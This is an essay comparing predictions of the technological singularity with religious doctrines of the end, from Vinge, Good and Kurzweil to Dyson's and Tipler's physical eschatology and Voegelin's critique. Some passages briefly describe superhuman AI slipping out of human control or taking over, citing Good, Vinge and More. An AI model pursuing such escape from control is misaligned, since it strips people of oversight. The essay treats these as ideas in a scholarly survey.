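# The technological singularity and religious eschatology: how two kinds of end-point prediction differ

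## The singularity, the eschaton and why they are compared

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes further change too fast or too strange to forecast with present models. The intelligence might belong to machines or to people enhanced by technology. Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

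Critics think they recognise a much older idea in the singularity forecast. In *Transhumanism has never been modern*, the physicist Richard Jones summarises the hopes of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the forecast's most visible promoter. Kurzweil hopes for a world of abundance where everyone lives for ever under the care of a benevolent superintelligence, and he expects it within the lifetime of people now alive. Jones points out that religions have told this story before. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci makes the historical claim that the belief that computers will become transcendently intelligent, and that people will "upload" their minds into them, results from Judaeo-Christian ideas about the end of the world that pervade Western culture.

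Defenders reply that a forecast based on a mechanism and a measured trend differs in kind from a prophecy. Vinge wrote that if he was wrong, engineers would fail to automate their increasingly complex design work, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, and the runaway would never start. The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complains that critics who talk of apocalyptic fantasy make the whole debate look illegitimate instead of answering its arguments. But he grants that some "singularities" are implausible or incoherent.

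### Who first said "rapture of the nerds"

Critics' shorthand for this charge is "the rapture of the nerds", a phrase most writers credit to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod. The Los Angeles Review of Books review *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* credits him with its first use and treats it as dismissive and ironic. In MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*, a character's wording is slightly different, "the Rapture for nerds", according to the SF Encyclopedia entry *Singularity*. Cosma Shalizi's review of the novel, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, was already using the phrase as a gloss on the singularity in September 1999.

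In the interview *Science fiction and politics*, MacLeod said that somebody else had coined "rapture of the nerds". His friend Charles Stross used the phrase as the title of a comic novel he wrote with Cory Doctorow in 2012. In a forum conversation that year, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, Stross recalled that MacLeod had picked the phrase up elsewhere, though Stross could not remember where. So MacLeod's 1998 novel popularised the phrase, but he probably did not coin it.

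Supporters of the idea made the joke too. In June 1999 the business magazine Red Herring (1999) reported that the Extropians, a Californian circle devoted to overcoming human limits through technology, spoke jokingly of "the technorapture" they expected by the 2030s. In MacLeod's novel, the nerds' predicted rapture happens, and they come through it as conscious beings.

### The religious terms

Eschatology is teaching about the end of the world, of history or of a person's life, and about what follows. The Christian doctrine that the dead will rise and face judgement is an example. The eschaton is the final state or event to which history leads, according to such a teaching. In the Book of Revelation it is the new Jerusalem, which comes down from heaven after the old earth has passed away.

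A world view is apocalyptic if it holds that a perfect age will soon replace the corrupt present one, suddenly and through an outside force. In the Book of Daniel's image of this, a stone not cut by human hands smashes a statue representing the kingdoms of the world, then grows into a mountain that fills the earth.

Millenarianism is the expectation of a collective, imminent and earthly age of bliss. Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot, taught that the ages of the law and the gospel would soon give way to an age of the spirit on earth. Believers disagree about how such an age arrives. Premillennialists expect a catastrophe first, while postmillennialists expect human effort to build the age gradually. Many nineteenth-century American Protestants hoped their missions and reform societies were building it.

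In some Protestant teaching, the rapture is the sudden taking up of believers from the earth before or during the last days. Its main biblical source is Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, in which living believers rise into the clouds to meet the Lord.

A transcendent hope, such as heaven, lies beyond the world and history, while an immanent one, such as the classless society, lies within them. The nineteenth-century Russian philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov, whom Jones counts among the forerunners of transhumanism (the movement to change human nature by technology), combined the two. He took the idea of resurrection from Christianity but expected science to achieve it, with people learning to direct every atom in the world so that they could reassemble their dead ancestors. The political philosopher Eric Voegelin objected to moves of this sort, and conservatives later turned his objection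 into a slogan, don't "immanentize the eschaton", which means don't treat a fulfilment that belongs beyond history as something to achieve inside it.

The joke about nerds doesn't quite fit these definitions. A rapture removes the faithful from a world that continues without them for a while, but in Vinge's essay nobody is taken away or chosen for their faith. Uploading is closer to a rapture, since some people might leave their bodies while others stayed behind. But Jones describes an age of plenty and long life that arrives soon and on this earth, which is a millennium, as he says himself.

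### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the discussion in 1958, through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his colleague John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, after which life in its familiar form could not go on. Ulam was paraphrasing von Neumann from memory, and the remark describes only an appearance, with no date and no mention of machines. Vinge, who quotes the passage, thought that von Neumann meant ordinary progress, not the creation of superhuman minds.

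Eden traces the metaphor to black holes, where density becomes infinite at the centre and no signal escapes from the interior. This explanation fits later usage well, but it fits Ulam's phrase "essential singularity" less well. Ulam and von Neumann were both mathematicians, and the phrase is a standard term in the theory of complex functions for a point near which a function behaves erratically.

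The mechanism came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" rather than a singularity. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

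In a 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, Vinge used the word "singularity" for the creation of intelligences greater than our own. He wrote that people would soon create them, and compared the transition to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. The characters of his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* spend the transition in suspended time and emerge to find that the rest of humanity has vanished, apparently into some higher state. Some readers later thought of the rapture, understandably, since the novel is about the people left behind.

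Vinge wrote the 1993 essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. It lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become "awake", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also concluded that a machine with such intelligence would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees, a consequence he thought Good had avoided.

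The essay is uneasy in tone. Vinge names human extinction as one possible result, and says he would be more comfortable regarding these "transcendental events" from a thousand years' distance instead of twenty. He imagines a universe "filled with benevolent gods" only when describing machines that obey built-in rules, a scheme he expected competition to defeat.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the idea to a mass readership and gave it a more hopeful tone. Kurzweil argued that information technologies improve exponentially and predicted the singularity for about 2045. He expected people to merge with their machines rather than lose out to them. Jones notes that Kurzweil called the freeing of thought from its biological limits "an essentially spiritual undertaking". People who argue that the singularity is a religious idea can find more to quote in Kurzweil than in Vinge,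 and far more than in Good.

### What the word has meant

By the late 1990s people were using "singularity" for several different claims. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three of them. Superintelligence is the creation of minds greater than human. Verticality is a point at which technology develops so fast that a graph of progress becomes nearly vertical. Unpredictability is a point beyond which nobody can foresee anything of substance. Bostrom thought Vinge seemed to believe all three but hadn't made clear which belonged to the definition. If the first two came true and the third failed, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or one whose nature Vinge had mistaken. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people would stop misunderstanding one another.

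The choice of definition also affects how closely the singularity resembles an eschaton. Superintelligence alone is a claim about what someone will build, and nothing has to end because of it. Verticality, or very rapid change, adds the suddenness of apocalyptic writing but no final state, since rapid change can continue. Bostrom thought that speed was not sufficient for a singularity. If people could manufacture things molecule by molecule but had no superintelligence, progress would be very fast by present standards, but designing complicated machines would still take years, so there would be no singularity. Unpredictability, which Bostrom wanted to leave out of the definition, concerns what forecasters don't know and leaves open whether anything ends.

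The philosopher Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, distinguished a different set of three meanings in a published dialogue, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002). The first is a wall, or prediction horizon, the time beyond which a forecaster can say nothing useful. Some people fix the wall at a date, while others, More observed, let it move forward as they approach it. The second is a takeover by AI, which he associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec. Machines pass quickly from human-level to superhuman intelligence, and humans have no guaranteed place in what follows, although in happier versions the machines raise people to their own level by uploading them. The third is a surge, in which technology transforms the human condition rapidly but in stages, with different people at different stages, and the rate of change never comes near infinity.

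More believed in the surge, thought it likely and denied that it was inevitable. It would take hard work and some luck.

These three differ greatly in how closely they resemble religious teaching. A moving horizon is hardly an eschatology. The takeover is close to apocalyptic because it is sudden, a power beyond human control brings it about, and in the happy version that power saves people. The surge resembles the postmillennial hope, in which human labour gradually builds a better age, except that More expects the age to keep changing and never reach perfection.

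Eden reported years later that the confusion persisted. He found that careful accounts share the ideas of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence but split into two scenarios. In one, AI becomes one of the greatest threats to human existence, while in the other, enhanced humans overcome disease, ageing and hunger. A critic who says "apocalypse" may mean either scenario.

More, though not one of the critics, also made the religious comparison. He feared that the old and popular idea of sudden salvation, which he called a meme set, would take over how people thought about the singularity, especially if they expected it at a specific time and as the inevitable result of other people's work. He had already met advocates of life extension who didn't exercise or eat well because they were counting on medicine to cure ageing first. He liked Vinge, but he thought Vinge's line about throwing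 away all the previous rules came "dangerously close to encouraging a belief in a Future Rapture".

Kurzweil reversed the accusation. He suggested that perhaps humans have an inclination towards salvation precisely in order to anticipate the singularity, and that irrational belief systems hijacked this inclination. The reply is clever, but Kurzweil concedes most of a critic's point by treating the singularity as the true object of religious hope.

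### The exchange of 1998

Bostrom made his division during the first long argument among futurists about what Vinge was claiming. Robin Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he organised it because the singularity had become the topic of thousands of conversations, which rarely stayed on one point long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment, among them Good, Moravec, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky and the physicist Frank Tipler, who had written a book arguing that physics leads to immortality. Thirteen commented, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' email list. The first post in the selection from that list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) discusses whether humans could understand posthumans at all.

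Several contributors raised religion unprompted by outside critics. The novelist David Brin placed Vinge in a long tradition of dreams of transcendence, most of them spiritual. He counted Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics, the nuclear enthusiasm of the 1950s and the space colonies of the 1970s as its technological branch. Such dreams, he noted, often come with contempt for the society around the dreamer. He then said he too thought a singularity highly likely, because weapons of mass destruction were spreading and only a rapid growth in wisdom could save people from them. "The alternative is simply too awful to accept," he wrote. That may be a reason to hope for a singularity, but treating it as a reason to expect one is the kind of wishful thinking a critic would predict.

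The Australian writer Damien Broderick, who called the singularity "the Spike", admitted that people had heard similar claims before in prophecies of the End Time and the Rapture, and regretted that the dates fell so close together. He defended the idea by saying that Vinge meant only a barrier to confident anticipation. He also passed on a warning from Anders Sandberg, another of Hanson's invitees, about the version in which people turn into something wholly unknowable. Sandberg thought it was all too easy to give that version eschatological overtones and see it as Destiny, and that people who do so come to feel helpless. Broderick (2012) returns to the comparison, wondering about a future state that is "neither Apocalypse nor Parousia but some secular mix of both", Parousia being the second coming of Christ.

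### The parts of a predicted end

A prediction of an end has five parts: what ends, what causes it, how people date it, what comes after, and what people should do in the meantime. People who disagree about comparing the singularity with the eschaton often focus on different parts, and each may be right about their own. Jones looks at what the prophets and the futurists promise, More's concern was how believers behave while they wait, and Vinge's defenders point to the cause and to the evidence for the date.

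In premillennial teaching about the rapture, God ends the present age. Believers look to scripture and the signs of the times for the date, although the Gospel of Matthew warns that no one knows the day or the hour. Life with Christ follows, and the duty of the living is to repent and keep watch. In Vinge's essay, an intelligence that people have set going ends the human era. He estimates the date from trends in hardware and offers only analogies for what comes afterwards. He thinks nobody can prevent the event if it is possible at all, but he compares it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and says that people are still free to choose the initial conditions.

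Not every prediction has all five parts. Physical eschatology is the scientific study of the far future and possible end of the universe. Its practitioners can say what will end, how, and roughly when, but they don't ask anyone to act on it.

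## What is said to end: the universe, time, or the human era

"The end of the world" can mean the destruction of all matter, the end of time, or only the close of an age. Religious writers have used the phrase in each of these senses, sometimes within a single scheme, and since the 1970s a few physicists have made calculations about the first two. Vinge's forecast is about the end of the human era, a smaller event than either. Whether it is too small to compare with the religious doctrines depends on what those doctrines claim.

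### Doctrines in which the physical world ends

The Bible's plainest prediction of the end of the universe is in the third chapter of the Second Letter of Peter. On the day of the Lord, the author writes, the heavens will pass away with a great noise and the elements will dissolve in fierce heat, after which believers can look for new heavens and a new earth. Scholars dispute how complete a destruction he meant. In the oldest manuscripts, the earth and everything done on it "will be found" after the fire, but later copyists wrote "burned up". A few lines earlier, the author says that the world of Noah's day perished in the Flood, even though the planet survived.

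Hal Lindsey, an American evangelical writer, read the passage as describing a physical process. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), which he wrote with Carole C. Carlson and which sold millions of copies, Christ loosens the atoms of the galaxy, causing the roar and the heat. Christ then puts the atoms back together as a new heaven and a new earth, where only people without a sinful nature will live.

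Lindsey placed this event at the end of a long timetable. The rapture comes first and removes the believers. Seven years of "Tribulation" follow, in which a ruler called the Antichrist brings peace, declares himself God and sets off a war that Lindsey took to be nuclear. Christ returns, destroys his enemies and reigns on earth for a thousand years. Some people still rebel, Christ judges them, and then the atoms come apart. So more than a thousand years separate the rapture, the event in the joke about nerds, from the end of the physical world, and most of what Lindsey's readers feared or hoped to see in their own lifetimes would happen while the planet still existed.

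The Quran describes a destruction on the same scale. God rolls up the heavens like a scroll and repeats the creation as he first began it. One trumpet blast strikes down nearly everyone in heaven and on earth, and a second raises the dead for judgement. Medieval Muslim theologians argued over whether God would annihilate bodies and create them afresh or scatter their parts and reassemble them. Lindsey answered much the same question with his claim about atoms.

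In the Hindu Puranas, compendia of myth and cosmology, the world ends repeatedly. The *Vishnu Purana* measures time in days of the god Brahma, each lasting 4.32 billion years. When a day ends, drought and fire consume the earth and the regions above it, rain floods what is left, and Vishnu sleeps on the waters for a night of equal length before creation resumes. After a hundred years of these days and nights, about 311 trillion human years, a larger dissolution returns the elements themselves to undifferentiated matter, and then that process also starts over. A believer in these cycles can therefore expect the world to be destroyed without expecting history to reach a final state. Any escape is through release from rebirth, which a person can attain at any point in the cycle.

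### Heat death and the science of the far future

Physicists developed their own account of the end in the nineteenth century. The second law of thermodynamics says that entropy, roughly the degree to which energy has spread out and become useless, never falls in a closed system. Hot things cool and cold things warm until everything is the same temperature, and then no engine or organism can function. When this happens to the whole universe, it is called heat death. In *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, Ćirković traces the idea to Hermann Helmholtz in 1854. After heat death, nothing worth calling an event happens, but space, matter and time continue.

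According to Ćirković, the astronomer Martin Rees first put "eschatology" in the title of an astrophysics paper in 1969, and Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin named the modern field physical eschatology in 1997. Ćirković argues that since the laws of physics hardly distinguish past from future, cosmologists have as much reason in principle to calculate forwards as to calculate backwards to the big bang. A forecast over trillions of years has to assume that the known laws are complete, and he accepts the philosopher Karl Popper's point that observation could never establish this.

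The physicist Freeman Dyson did most to make the study of the end of the universe respectable. In *Time without end*, Dyson (1979) complained that the few existing papers had an apologetic or joking tone, and he hoped the subject would stop being "merely a branch of theology". He also broke with scientific custom by arguing that nobody could calculate the distant future in detail without considering what intelligent beings might do to it, and therefore what they would want.

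In 1979 astronomers did not know whether the universe was closed, with enough matter for gravity to stop and reverse its expansion, or open, and would expand forever. Dyson preferred an open universe and worked out what would happen in it if nobody interfered.

| Event in an open universe, by Dyson's estimates | Years |
|---|---|
| The longest-lived stars have burned out and cooled | 10^14 |
| Passing stars have pulled planets away from their suns | 10^15 |
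| Stars have drifted out of their galaxies | 10^19 |
| Black holes with the mass of the sun have evaporated | 10^64 |
| Solid rock flows like a liquid | 10^65 |
| All ordinary matter has turned to iron | 10^1500 |
| Matter has collapsed into black holes, on the assumption Dyson thought likeliest | 10^(10^26) |

These numbers assume that the proton, one of the particles in every atomic nucleus, never decays. If it does, all matter eventually turns into radiation and the later rows no longer apply. Dyson was struck that things kept happening as far ahead as he could calculate. He concluded that in the open universe "history has no end".

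### How life might think for ever

A separate problem was whether anyone could be there to see it. Dyson, who called himself a philosophical optimist, began his solution with the working hypothesis that consciousness depends only on structure, not on the particular substances in a brain. Life could then move into some other body, perhaps a cloud of charged dust grains. Otherwise, it would need warmth and liquid water and would die when the fuel ran out.

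Dyson then proposed a scaling law. If someone copied a creature so that the copy and its surroundings ran at half the original temperature, he assumed, the copy would feel the same to itself but live half as fast. Each of its thoughts would also use half as much energy, because a thought produces a fixed amount of entropy and the energy needed to produce it is proportional to temperature. The copy would therefore use a quarter of the power. Under this law, the speed of thought is proportional to the temperature θ, and power consumption is proportional to θ², so a society that keeps cooling can reduce its power consumption faster than its thinking slows.

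Slowing down is not enough, because a creature must also radiate away its waste heat. As its temperature θ drops, the most heat a radiator of fixed size can emit falls as θ³, faster than the creature's heat production. Below a certain temperature, the creature cannot get rid of all the heat it produces.

Dyson's answer was hibernation, in which the society thinks in bursts and sleeps in between while its radiators keep working. In his example, the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake both fall as t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. The rate of thinking then falls as t^(−3/4), and the total amount of thought grows without limit as t^(1/4), so the total doubles each time the universe becomes sixteen times older. Power use falls as t^(−9/8), just quickly enough for the total energy used over all future time to be finite. For a society as complex as present-day humanity,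 Dyson estimated that total at about as much energy as the sun gives off in eight hours.

Dyson also wanted memory to grow, since he thought immortality hardly worth having if people had to erase their origins to make room for new experience. A memory made of a fixed number of digital parts eventually fills up, but the angle between two stars can store more digits as the stars move apart and astronomers measure it more precisely. A civilisation could therefore keep its archives in quantities like this. Dyson claimed only to have shown that known physics didn't obviously forbid any of this equipment, not to have designed it.

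In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a fixed energy in empty space that pushes everything apart. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman worked out what this would mean for the future of life. An accelerating universe has a horizon, about 18 billion light years away on their figures, and no new information can arrive from beyond it. In a little more than two trillion years, light from everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies will have stretched too far for anyone to detect.

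Dyson's scheme works only if living things can keep getting colder forever, and a cosmological constant prevents this. It leaves the universe with a very faint background of heat radiation that settles at a fixed temperature, and a creature can get colder than that only by running a refrigerator, which uses energy. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* compares this with a universe dominated by ordinary matter, where the background temperature falls as t^(−2/3), quickly enough for hibernation to succeed. With a cosmological constant, no schedule of sleeping and waking allows life to survive indefinitely.

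Krauss and Starkman thought that Dyson's plan would fail even if the universe's expansion were not accelerating. A hibernating society depends on alarm clocks, and every alarm clock eventually breaks. A mind with finite memory has to delete things to go on thinking, and deleting them uses energy. So in any universe they considered, a civilisation could have only a finite, though huge, number of thoughts. This argument is less secure than the one from temperature. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that life could escape this limit if it ran on analogue rather than digital machinery. But he conceded that his scenario doesn't work if the acceleration continues.

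### Tipler's Omega Point

Frank Tipler, one of the physicists Hanson had invited to discuss Vinge, looked for eternal life in the opposite kind of universe, a closed one that collapses in a big crunch. This seems unpromising, because in a crunch the light from other stars becomes so intense that the sky grows hotter than the insides of the stars, according to Prospect's *The science of eternity*. Dyson said that the thought of a closed universe gave him claustrophobia. He had also calculated that fitting infinite experience into its last moments would take infinite energy.

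Tipler replied, in effect, that infinite energy is available. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (Tipler, 2007) starts from the result that a closed universe has zero total energy, because the negative energy of gravity exactly cancels the positive energy of matter and radiation. As the universe shrinks, its gravitational energy falls toward minus infinity, so the positive energy must grow without limit to balance it.

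To use this energy, life has to steer the collapse. The philosopher John Leslie explains how in his London Review of Books review of Tipler's 1994 book, *The Physics of Immortality*. The universe shrinks unevenly, squeezed hardest first along one axis and then along another, and our descendants draw power from the squeezing. They must have colonised the whole universe before the collapse begins, perhaps a trillion years from now. By nudging the contraction, they also keep event horizons from forming, so that no region loses contact with the rest and light can travel right round the universe infinitely many times, first in one direction and then in another.

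In Tipler's scenario, everything speeds up as the universe gets hotter. The heat vaporises flesh and silicon, but minds survive by moving into tougher materials, and they think faster and faster. The end arrives after a finite time on an ordinary clock, but these minds have infinitely many thoughts before then. The end is a singularity in the physicist's strict sense, a boundary where density becomes infinite and spacetime stops. If there are no event horizons, this boundary is a single point, which Tipler called the Omega Point, a name he borrowed from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

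Tipler identified the Omega Point with God. He thought the last civilisation would know everything about the past and would simulate every person who ever lived. Because he considered a person to be a structure rather than a particular piece of matter, he held that a perfect simulation would be that person raised from the dead. He also held that the laws of physics require all this to happen. If the universe expanded for ever, black holes would evaporate completely, which he believed would destroy information and violate quantum mechanics. He concluded that the universe must collapse, and must do so without horizons. He thought only living beings could arrange that, so life must survive to the end.

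Several steps in this argument are open to doubt. Rees told Tipler at a conference that many physicists, including himself, don't accept the step about black holes. Leslie doubted that anyone could recover the information needed for the resurrections, because scattering has thoroughly scrambled the light that carried it. Tipler also infers what the universe must provide from what life needs, a form of reasoning common in theology but unusual in physics. Ćirković lists the book in his guide to the field but finds its quasi-religious language "mostly just funny or absurd".

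The 1998 discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating damaged Tipler's theory more than Dyson's, because Tipler's depends on the universe collapsing. Tipler admits that if the acceleration lasts forever, the entire theory is false. He told Horgan, in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, that his main mistake was to predict a period of acceleration while the universe was contracting rather than expanding. To save the theory, he predicted that future civilisations will turn matter entirely into energy for fuel, and that this will cancel the acceleration and make the universe collapse. Our descendants could reach only part of the universe, so other civilisations must be doing the same, roughly one every 10 billion light years. Tipler proposed laboratory tests for some of the physics behind this, but the main reason to believe in these distant civilisations is that the theory depends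 on them.

### Where cosmology stands in 2026

A collapse of the universe is being discussed again, though only as a remote possibility. The evidence comes mainly from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey in Arizona that maps tens of millions of galaxies. Dark energy is the name for whatever drives the universe's accelerating expansion, and its simplest form is a cosmological constant. In March 2025 the DESI team reported signs that dark energy is weakening. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, compares the universe to a racing driver easing off the accelerator, whose car still gains speed but less quickly than before. If dark energy weakened enough, gravity could pull everything back together.

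Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its density. For a cosmological constant, w is always −1. One set of measurements collected by Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, gives a present value near −0.8, with lower values in the past. In 2025 the combined data differed from a cosmological constant by 4.2 sigma, a measure of how unlikely a result is to be a fluke, but corrections to the supernova data have since reduced this to between 3.2 and 3.4. Physicists require 5 sigma to announce a discovery. Lahav and Shah translate 3.2 sigma into odds of about five to one in favour of changing dark energy, which they don't consider conclusive. Without the supernova data, *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) reports a 2.7 sigma preference for changing dark energy.

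Experts disagree about what to make of this. Schilling quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as very convinced by the result, and the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou as more confident that the interpretation is wrong than the DESI team is that it is right. The finding that the expansion is accelerating appears to hold for now, as Lea (2026) reported in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*. The European space telescope Euclid should help to settle the remaining questions. It released images and catalogues of about a billion objects in November 2026, but *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)* (Aussel, 2026) schedules the products that cosmologists need for June 2027. In *Euclid DR1-Foundation*, the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) therefore expects no official cosmology results before mid-2027.

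Even if dark energy is weakening, the universe won't necessarily collapse. In both of the main models that Lahav and Shah compare, it expands for ever. With a cosmological constant, the expansion keeps accelerating. With the changing dark energy that best fits the data, matter dominates again in about 6 billion years and the expansion rate falls towards zero. A collapse requires something more. In *The Lifespan of our Universe*, Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025) explain the DESI data with a very light hypothetical particle and a negative cosmological constant, which pulls instead of pushing. In their best fit, the universe lasts 33 billion years in total and has about 19 billion left. Lahav and Shah also mention a "Big Rip", in which dark energy grows strong enough to pull atoms apart. This resembles the end Lindsey described, but current measurements don't point to it.

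If dark energy faded and the universe expanded forever, that would help Dyson's proposal more than Tipler's, which requires the universe to collapse. Once matter dominated again, the background temperature could resume falling forever, as Dyson's hibernation requires, and only the general objections about alarm clocks and memory would remain.

None of these outcomes is close. The earliest of them lies billions of years away, beyond the death of the sun.

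### McKenna and the end of time in 2012

Terence McKenna, an American writer best known for advocating psychedelic drugs, predicted that time would end within his readers' lifetimes. He and his brother Dennis published the theory in *The Invisible Landscape* (1975), and Terence later called it Timewave Zero.

McKenna started from the *I Ching*, the ancient Chinese book of divination, which contains 64 figures of six lines each. He counted how many lines change between each figure and the next in the traditional order, and combined the counts into a graph. The graph was supposed to measure "novelty", his word for the rise of new and more complex forms, with a fall in the graph meaning an increase in novelty. He took the figures' 384 lines to stand for 384 days, then nested the same pattern inside cycles 64 times longer, and 64 times longer again, until the cycles covered the history of the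 universe.

In the other direction, the cycles get shorter. The last 384 days contain a final cycle of six days, followed by cycles of two and a quarter hours, about two minutes, and two seconds, each contained in the one before. Infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time, and when they end, the graph reaches zero and novelty has no limit. McKenna called this moment the eschaton. His guesses about what it would be like included the invention of time travel.

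McKenna had to line the graph up with history to get a date from it. He took the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 as the start of a cycle lasting a little over 67 years, which put the end in mid-November 2012. He later moved the end date to 21 December, when a long cycle of the ancient Maya calendar was due to finish.

Like Tipler, McKenna fitted an infinite series into a finite time. But Tipler derived his series from equations for a collapsing universe, and others could show that the universe does not seem to be collapsing. McKenna based his on the order of the figures in a book of divination and gave no physical reason why events should follow it. Of the futurist theories discussed here, McKenna's best fits the charge that critics bring against the singularity, and it also depends least on any trend in technology.

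### The human era

In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected "the human era" to end and history to continue into a "Post-Human Era". He compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth, which transformed the planet's surface but did not affect the stars.

Vinge mentions the physics of the far future in one parenthesis. He asks what people would want from a singularity that met their most extravagant hopes, and answers that immortality would be possible, or at least a life "as long as we can make the universe survive". There he cites Dyson's 1979 lectures and *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, a 1986 book by John Barrow and Tipler, only to say how long a mind could last. Time continues after his singularity, and the end of the universe remains a distant limit on whatever comes next. The word "make" may imply that minds could prolong the universe, as Tipler hoped, but Vinge doesn't pursue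 the idea.

He was more interested in what such a long life would do to a person. He thought a mind of fixed capacity would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, so anyone who wanted to live indefinitely would have to keep growing and might end up with little fellow feeling for the person they had once been. Tipler had a similar complaint about Dyson's future, in which isolated minds of limited complexity would eventually repeat the same thoughts. Leslie doubted that this would be so terrible, since a pleasure that returns exactly as it was can't have become boring.

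Tipler's timetable shows how far apart the two kinds of end are. He expected computers to match human intelligence by about 2030 and overtake it soon afterwards, which is roughly Vinge's forecast. In Tipler's book this is an early step, after which the machines or their descendants spend perhaps a trillion years colonising the universe before it starts to collapse. Kurzweil also looks beyond the singularity to the whole universe, but he expects intelligence to spread through it and wake it up, which would not end it.

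The outcome in Vinge's essay that most resembles a final state is the one where the singularity does not happen. He wrote that people would probably regard that future as a golden age, but that it would also be "an end of progress". Vinge noted that the molecular biologist Gunther Stent had predicted a very similar future in 1969.

### Whether the end of an era is the end of a world

A critic can answer that if people lose their world of work, families and institutions, it hardly matters to them that the galaxies remain. Vinge thought that extinction might not be the scariest result. He imagined minds of about human ability serving as parts of larger ones, some with a single-minded devotion to their task that would count as madness today, and anyone who lived to see that could reasonably call it the end of the world.

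Scripture gives this objection some support. In the King James Bible the disciples ask Jesus for a sign of "the end of the world", but the Greek word translated as "world" is *aion*, which means an age. The Second Letter of Peter says that a world perished in a flood, though the earth itself survived. Lindsey's rapture also closes an age, and the earth still has a thousand years left after it. If a prediction counted as apocalyptic only when it destroyed the physical universe, much of Christian apocalyptic writing would not qualify. So Vinge's defenders can't show that his prediction isn't apocalyptic just by pointing out that the universe would survive.

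The strength of the objection depends on which outcome the critic has in mind. The rise of humans did not end the world for chimpanzees, although their survival now depends on humans. The fall of the Aztec capital in 1521 destroyed a political and religious order, but more than a million people still speak the Aztecs' language. In the best case Vinge could imagine, humans become their own successors, and those who prefer to stay as they are are treated kindly. He thought much of what people value, including knowledge and memory, need never be lost.

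But even this kindest version involves a loss. Vinge wrote that the singularity posed a problem beyond humans losing their central place. He argued that minds able to copy themselves, merge and change size would have no use for the idea of a separate, lasting self, on which he thought ordinary notions of good and evil depend. If Vinge was right about such minds, "the end of the human era" means more than a change of rulers, since a conquered people keeps that idea, and the critic has a case even where nobody dies.

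Vinge's singularity still differs from a last judgement in whom it affects. In the Quran, everyone who has ever lived rises to face God when the trumpet sounds, and in Lindsey's scheme everyone undergoes the final sorting. The singularity does not affect people who died before it. It also isn't the last event. Vinge's post-humans could look back on it, disagree about its meaning and later come to an end themselves. If the expansion of the universe goes on accelerating, they will face the same shortage of energy that Krauss and Starkman predicted for everyone else.

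## "Immanentizing the eschaton": Voegelin's charge and whether it fits

Eric Voegelin was born in Germany, lost his university post in Vienna after the Nazis took over Austria in 1938, and emigrated to the United States. In *The New Science of Politics*, Voegelin (1952) argued that modern political movements had taken a Christian hope about the next world and were trying to fulfil it in this one. He was worried about final states that people expect to reach inside history, so the fact that Vinge's singularity would leave the universe intact does not exempt it from his charge.

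*The New Science of Politics* grew out of six lectures in Chicago, and it criticizes politics, not machines. Voegelin accused people of misunderstanding the meaning of history, whereas the singularity is a forecast of an event, with a date and a mechanism. Whether forecasters make the mistake he described depends on what they think the event would mean.

### Augustine, Joachim and the third age

The first Christians expected Christ to return soon. According to the Book of Revelation, he would then reign on earth with his saints for a thousand years. When he did not return, theologians had to explain what the church was for. In Voegelin's account, Augustine, a North African bishop, gave the lasting answer in *The City of God* in the early fifth century. He dismissed the literal millennium as "ridiculous fables" and said the thousand years were the present age, in which Christ already reigns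 through the church.

Augustine also separated two kinds of history. Sacred history leads to Christ and the church, and its fulfilment lies beyond time. Profane history, in which empires rise and fall, has no such direction, and the world grows old until the end comes. A Christian could therefore know the soul's destiny without knowing what purpose the fall of Rome served. An earlier bishop, Eusebius of Caesarea, had claimed that the peace of the Roman Empire fulfilled biblical prophecy. But Augustine, commenting on the psalm that says God makes wars cease to the ends of the earth, noted that this had not yet happened, since there were still wars.

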